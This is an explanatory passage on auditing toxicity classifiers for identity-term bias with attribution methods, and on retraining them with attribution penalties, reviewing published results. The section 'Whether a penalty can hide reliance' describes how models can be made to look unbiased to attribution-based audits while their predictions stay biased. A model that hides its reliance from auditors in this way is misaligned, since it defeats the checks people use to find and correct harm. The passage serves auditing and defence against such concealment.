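An auditor has little reason to compute attributions for a comment with a clean swap, because swapping the group measures unfairness directly. Running the classifier once more for each alternative group gives the exact change in its output, while the best attribution in the table for race had a correlation of 0.66 with that change. The swap also takes less computation. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, IG on Qwen3-4B took 1.8 seconds per comment and about 102 GB of memory across two graphics processors.

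In many comments, though, the identity term can't simply be swapped for another. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where changing one word is not enough. A comment about Ramadan or a Pride parade may have no counterpart for another group. A language model can rewrite the whole comment, but *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* warns that the classifier's score can change artificially if the new text differs too much from the original. An attribution needs only the original comment. The auditor can first test several attribution methods on comments that are easy to swap, then use the best one to select which of the other comments to read more closely.

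IG can also reveal shortcuts the auditor didn't anticipate, because it scores every token in a comment, including names, places and word fragments, whereas a swap test covers only the terms the auditor chose. To search for these shortcuts, an auditor can collect harmless comments that the classifier flags, average each token's score for the toxic logit, and examine the highest-scoring tokens first. Wang and colleagues' results don't show how well this works, because they measured reliance only on terms chosen in advance. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment with planted actors' names, IG was worse than LIME at distinguishing a shortcut name from an ordinary one, so it makes sense to run a second method.

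Each surprising word then needs its own test. If "mosque" ranks high, the auditor can replace it with "church" and with "library" in the same comments and measure how the logit changes. If the logit falls with both replacements, this would suggest that the classifier reacts to "mosque" itself, whereas a fall only with "library" would suggest that it reacts to places of worship in general.

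## Retraining a classifier to rely less on identity terms

When an audit confirms a shortcut, the developer has to repair the classifier. Adding harmless text to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues did, removed less than a third of the disparity in false alarms. An attribution penalty instead changes the training objective. The program computes how much of each prediction comes from identity terms and increases the training loss as that amount grows.

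### The penalty

Liu and Avci introduced a penalty based on integrated gradients (IG) in 2019. For one comment, their loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = classification loss + λ × Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the IG attribution of word i for the toxicity probability, and tᵢ is a target the developer chooses. Liu and Avci set the target to 0 for identity terms and to the attribution itself for every other word, so those other words add nothing to the loss. The weight λ controls the penalty's strength.

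They tried powers of ten for λ and chose 1,000,000, which gave the best classification results on a separate set of comments. If a harmless comment gets a toxicity probability of 0.915, its classification loss is −ln(0.085), or about 2.5. An attribution of just 0.01 on "gay" adds a penalty of 0.01² × 1,000,000 = 100. Training can therefore reduce the total loss far more by driving the attribution towards 0 than by correcting the classification.

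The penalty is slow to compute because the attribution is built from gradients. Adjusting the weights requires calculating how each weight affects those gradients, which means taking gradients of gradients. Training Liu and Avci's small convolutional network took 30 minutes instead of 1 with 50 steps on the line from baseline to comment, and 6 minutes with 10 steps.

The same formula can also raise attributions. When Liu and Avci set the target attribution to 1 for a list of toxic words, accuracy improved considerably for networks trained on only 1% or 5% of the data. The benefit shrank with more data because the network learned to use those words on its own.

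### Results on Wikipedia comments

The penalty lowered the average attribution of "gay" from 0.272 to 0.000. It also changed the network's predictions. The toxicity probability of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while that of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144, narrowing the gap from 0.83 to 0.003.

Liu and Avci compared the penalty with two simpler remedies. One gives comments that contain identity terms more weight in training. The other, token replacement, substitutes the same special token for every identity term. They also took a finished classifier and trained it for two more passes through the data with the penalty. These are averages over five runs:

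| Training | F1, all test comments | F1, comments with identity terms | AUC, templates | False positive disparity, templates | False negative disparity, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight | 0.739 | 0.704 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Token replacement | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IG penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
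| IG penalty, added later | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Each disparity is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate.

Token replacement has zero disparity because it turns "I am gay" and "I am straight" into the same input. But it did much worse on real comments. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points on comments with identity terms and by 1.6 points on all comments. Liu and Avci suggest that the replacement removes useful information. That can't be the whole explanation unless about three quarters of the comments contain an identity term. With a smaller share, accuracy must also have fallen on comments that the replacement left unchanged.

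The IG penalty nearly eliminated the disparities without an apparent loss on real comments. The 0.024 gain in F1 may be due to chance, because Liu and Avci report variances of up to 0.012 between runs. If that figure is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.11, several times the gain.

The disparity results come only from templates, which Liu and Avci acknowledge may contain their writers' biases. They also note that someone has to supply the list of terms, and that the penalty makes the network disregard a listed term even when it is an insult, as in "That's so gay".

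### Keeping the effect of context

The last limitation is more serious for hate speech than for toxicity in general, because hate speech depends on who the target is. Suppose h is 1 if a comment contains a hostile word, i is 1 if it contains an identity term, and the logit is

f(h, i) = 3h + bi + chi

The number b is the effect of the identity term alone, and c is the extra effect when it appears with the hostile word. IG attributes b to the identity term in a comment that contains only that term, and b + c/2 in a comment that contains both words. A penalty on both attributions is 0 only if b and c are both 0, and then the classifier can no longer treat hostility towards a group differently from other hostility.

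Kennedy and colleagues instead penalised the square of the term's Sampling and Occlusion score, which averages the effect of removing a word over many sampled contexts. If one in ten sampled contexts contains the hostile word, the term's score is b + 0.1c in both comments. The penalty is then 0 for b = −0.2 and c = 2, although the term lowers the harmless comment's logit by 0.2 and raises the hostile comment's from 3 to 4.8. A penalty on plain occlusion would not be 0 for these values, because the term's occlusion scores are b in the harmless comment and b + c in the hostile one.

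Kennedy and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT with two datasets. The Gab Hate Corpus has 24,353 training posts, of which 2,027 are hateful. The other has 7,896 training sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, of which 1,059 are hateful. To choose the terms, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the Gab posts and picked 25 group names from its highest-weighted words. They used ten of these for Stormfront.

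To measure false alarms, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 terms, and 5,000 containing the ten. They assumed that none of the articles contained hate speech, except possibly in quotations, so they counted every flag as an error. In the table, α is the weight of the penalty, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Gab, F1 | Gab, articles flagged | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront, articles flagged |
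|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Terms deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 53.8 | 4.6% |
| Sampling and Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| Sampling and Occlusion penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

On Gab, the stronger Sampling and Occlusion penalty more than halved the false alarms and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the terms reduced false alarms almost as much but lowered F1 by over four points, mainly because the classifier missed more hate speech. The occlusion penalty also lowered F1 by almost four points, which is consistent with the argument about context. The highest F1 and the fewest false alarms came from different values of α, so a developer has to choose between them.

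The penalty also changed which words the classifier relied on. In the ranking of words by average score, "muslim" fell by 1,855 places. "Mosques" and "muhammad" fell by 260 and 635 places although neither was on the list, so the effect spread to related words. A slur against Jews also fell by 90 places, which is less welcome. The new top twenty includes "traitor" and "poisoned", which suit hateful posts, but also "alive", "ought" and "stayed", which could be new shortcuts.

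The Sampling and Occlusion penalty needs only the network's outputs, so it avoids gradients of gradients. One pass through the Gab data took about 20 minutes instead of 5. To save time during training, Kennedy and colleagues sampled only 5 contexts per term and replaced 5 neighbouring words, compared with 20 of each for analysis.

### An attempt to reproduce the results

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated these experiments with the original code. They report that they confirmed the improvements on Stormfront but not the main claim about Gab, that a classifier finds more of the hate speech with the Sampling and Occlusion penalty than with the terms deleted.

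The results Purohit and colleagues report suggest almost the opposite of their conclusion. On Stormfront, the classifier with the stronger penalty flagged 9.1% of the news articles and ordinary BERT flagged 8.1%, so false alarms did not fall. F1 was nearly the same, at 56.9 and 56.5. On Gab, the classifier with the weaker penalty found 66% of the hateful posts, compared with 56% after the terms were deleted. Kennedy and colleagues had reported this gain too, although all the classifiers scored lower than in the original paper. Purohit and colleagues seem to have counted the lower scores as a failure to reproduce the comparison.

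In the repeat, the penalty also reduced false alarms on Gab, but only from 29.5% to 25.4%, while the plain occlusion penalty reduced them to 9.8%. Purohit and colleagues describe their results as averages over ten runs, but also say they had no time to run the Sampling and Occlusion version several times. The evidence from both teams therefore suggests that false alarms fall on Gab, though by an uncertain amount, and is divided on Stormfront.

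### Which fairness measures improved

Wang and colleagues compared penalties based on several attribution methods, using comments about race, gender and religion. Unlike earlier work, they chose the penalty strength for each fairness measure that best balanced accuracy and that measure on validation comments. Each reported improvement can therefore come from a different model, so a developer who deploys one model may not get all of them.

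The penalties consistently reduced the disparity in false negatives. For gender, they also made accuracy more even between groups. For race, they reduced individual unfairness, which is how much the score changes when one group replaces another. For religion, they reduced all the disparities in error rates. Most methods did this with little or no loss of accuracy. Penalties on attention worked well for BERT, and penalties on gradient times input gave a good balance across models.

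Wang and colleagues tried IG only for race bias in BERT because it uses so much memory. Computing IG for one comment took 7 GB even without training, compared with 0.6 GB for gradient times input. Training with a penalty also requires tracking how every weight affects the result. They left out DeepLIFT, DecompX and KernelSHAP because these are hard to differentiate.

The table shows the IG results in percentage points. The L1 penalty corresponds to the mean of a token's score vector, and the L2 penalty corresponds to the vector's length.

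| Measure | No penalty | IG penalty, L1 | IG penalty, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy disparity | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| False positive disparity | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| False negative disparity | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The L1 penalty removed about three quarters of the false negative disparity, but each penalty at least tripled the false positive disparity. Individual unfairness fell by only about a fifth, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to between 77.7% and 78.6%. Wang and colleagues write that IG balanced accuracy and individual unfairness well, but their combined score for the two was slightly lower with the penalty than without it. The table repeats a figure across different measures for each penalty (3.34 for L1 and 3.42 for L2), which may be a copying error. The repeated figures don't affect the rise in false positive disparity with L2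 or the fall in false negative disparity with L1.

Training on extra copies of comments with the group names swapped lowers individual unfairness much more than attribution penalties do. In the experiments on combining methods, it brought individual unfairness for race down to 0.55, compared with 1.47 for an L1 penalty on gradient times input. But in the main experiments it raised the false negative disparity from 10.0 to 18.5 points, while the attribution penalties reduced it.

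Combining the two reduced individual unfairness for race to 0.001. Wang and colleagues present this as a promising preliminary result but give no accuracy or error rates for the combined models. A classifier that gave every comment the same score would have an individual unfairness of 0, so the figure alone doesn't show that the combination works.

Penalizing a classifier's reliance on the short list of pronouns that Wang and colleagues tried for detecting gender bias reduced that bias about as much as using a fuller list.

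### Whether a penalty can hide reliance

If a developer trains a classifier with a penalty on an identity term's attribution, a low attribution is no longer independent evidence that the classifier has stopped using the term. The loss also falls if the classifier still uses the term in a way that the attribution method misses.

Suppose p is 1 if a comment contains "people", g is 1 if it contains "gay", and the logit is

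f(p, g) = 4pg − 2g

For a comment with both "gay" and "people", the logit is 2. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for "people" is 4α, which averages to 2, and the gradient for "gay" is 4α − 2, which averages to 0. IG therefore gives "people" a score of 2 and "gay" a score of 0, so an IG penalty on "gay" is 0. But the classifier still relies on "gay", since replacing it with "tall", a word the classifier ignores, lowers the logit from 2 to 0. In a comment with "gay" but not "people", IG would give "gay" −2 and the penalty would apply. A classifier can therefore most easily rely on an identity term without being penalized when the term nearly always appears with the same other word.

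People can produce such effects on purpose. *You shouldn't trust me* (2020), by Dimanov and co-authors, describes a simple modification to a trained model that makes many popular attribution methods give misleading results, with little change in accuracy. The modification can hide that a model discriminates based on a sensitive feature. Wang and colleagues cite two more papers from the same year, one by Slack and co-authors on LIME and SHAP and one by Pruthi and co-authors on attention. Both also found that developers can train models so that sensitive features appear to have low importance while the predictions stay biased.

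These manipulations were deliberate, so they don't show how often an ordinary penalty hides a model's reliance on identity terms. Liu and Avci's penalty closed the gap between the predictions for "I am gay" and "I am straight", and Kennedy and colleagues' penalty reduced false alarms on news articles. Both tests measured predictions, so hiding the reliance could not alone have produced either result. But the results don't rule out some hidden reliance in other comments.

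Wang and colleagues tested the concern by auditing their retrained BERT models for race bias again. They had chosen these models' penalty strength to reduce individual unfairness. For each attribution method, they compared the retrained models' fairness correlation with that of the original model. This correlation is high when reliance on identity terms tracks individual unfairness.

Occlusion remained useful after retraining, as did the L2 norms of the gradient, gradient times input and DeepLIFT. Attention became much less useful, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. IG, including its L2 norm, also became less useful in models trained with gradient-based penalties. The averaged signed gradient hardly changed, but its correlation was already only 0.06 in the original BERT model.

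This is reassuring about occlusion, with some limits. Wang and colleagues' measure depends on how reliance varies between comments, not on how large it is. If a penalty shrank every attribution to a hundredth of its size, the correlation would stay the same, but an auditor who treated attributions below a fixed value as harmless would miss the bias. Wang and colleagues think this difference explains why Dimanov and co-authors, who looked only at the size of attributions, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Also, no one trained these models to deceive an auditor, and occlusion might fail on a model trained to do so.

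### Checks after retraining

The retrained classifier should go through the audit alongside the old one, on the same comments. Results vary between runs, so it helps to train several versions with different random initializations.

Group swaps are the first test to run on the retrained classifier, because they don't depend on attributions. They should include control words and identity terms that were not on the penalty list, such as "bisexual" and "Sikh" if the developer penalised "gay" and "Muslim".

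The swap test should include hateful texts as well as harmless ones, because a strong penalty can make a classifier ignore the target of an attack. High overall accuracy doesn't rule out this problem. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models on HateCheck. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) above 0.95, but swapping only the identity term changed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. Hy4 missed 32 hateful texts about women, including "I really can't stand women like you."

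The auditor should then compute attributions with a method that the penalty did not use, such as occlusion after an IG penalty or the L2 norm of the gradient after an occlusion penalty. Comparing each token's average score before and after retraining can show whether the classifier has shifted from relying on the penalised terms to relying on related words such as "mosque", or unrelated ones such as "stayed". The auditor should run a separate swap test for each word whose score has risen sharply.

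The last check should compare both false positive and false negative rates across groups on real comments. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with IG, the disparity in false negatives improved while the disparity in false positives got worse, so a developer who reported only false negatives would have missed the harm. Retraining can also shift all the scores, as it did for "I am straight". Fewer false positives at the old threshold may therefore mean only that the new classifier flags less of everything. The developer can allow for this by choosing a threshold at which the new classifier catches the same share of toxic comments as the old one, and then comparing the groups' false positive rates.
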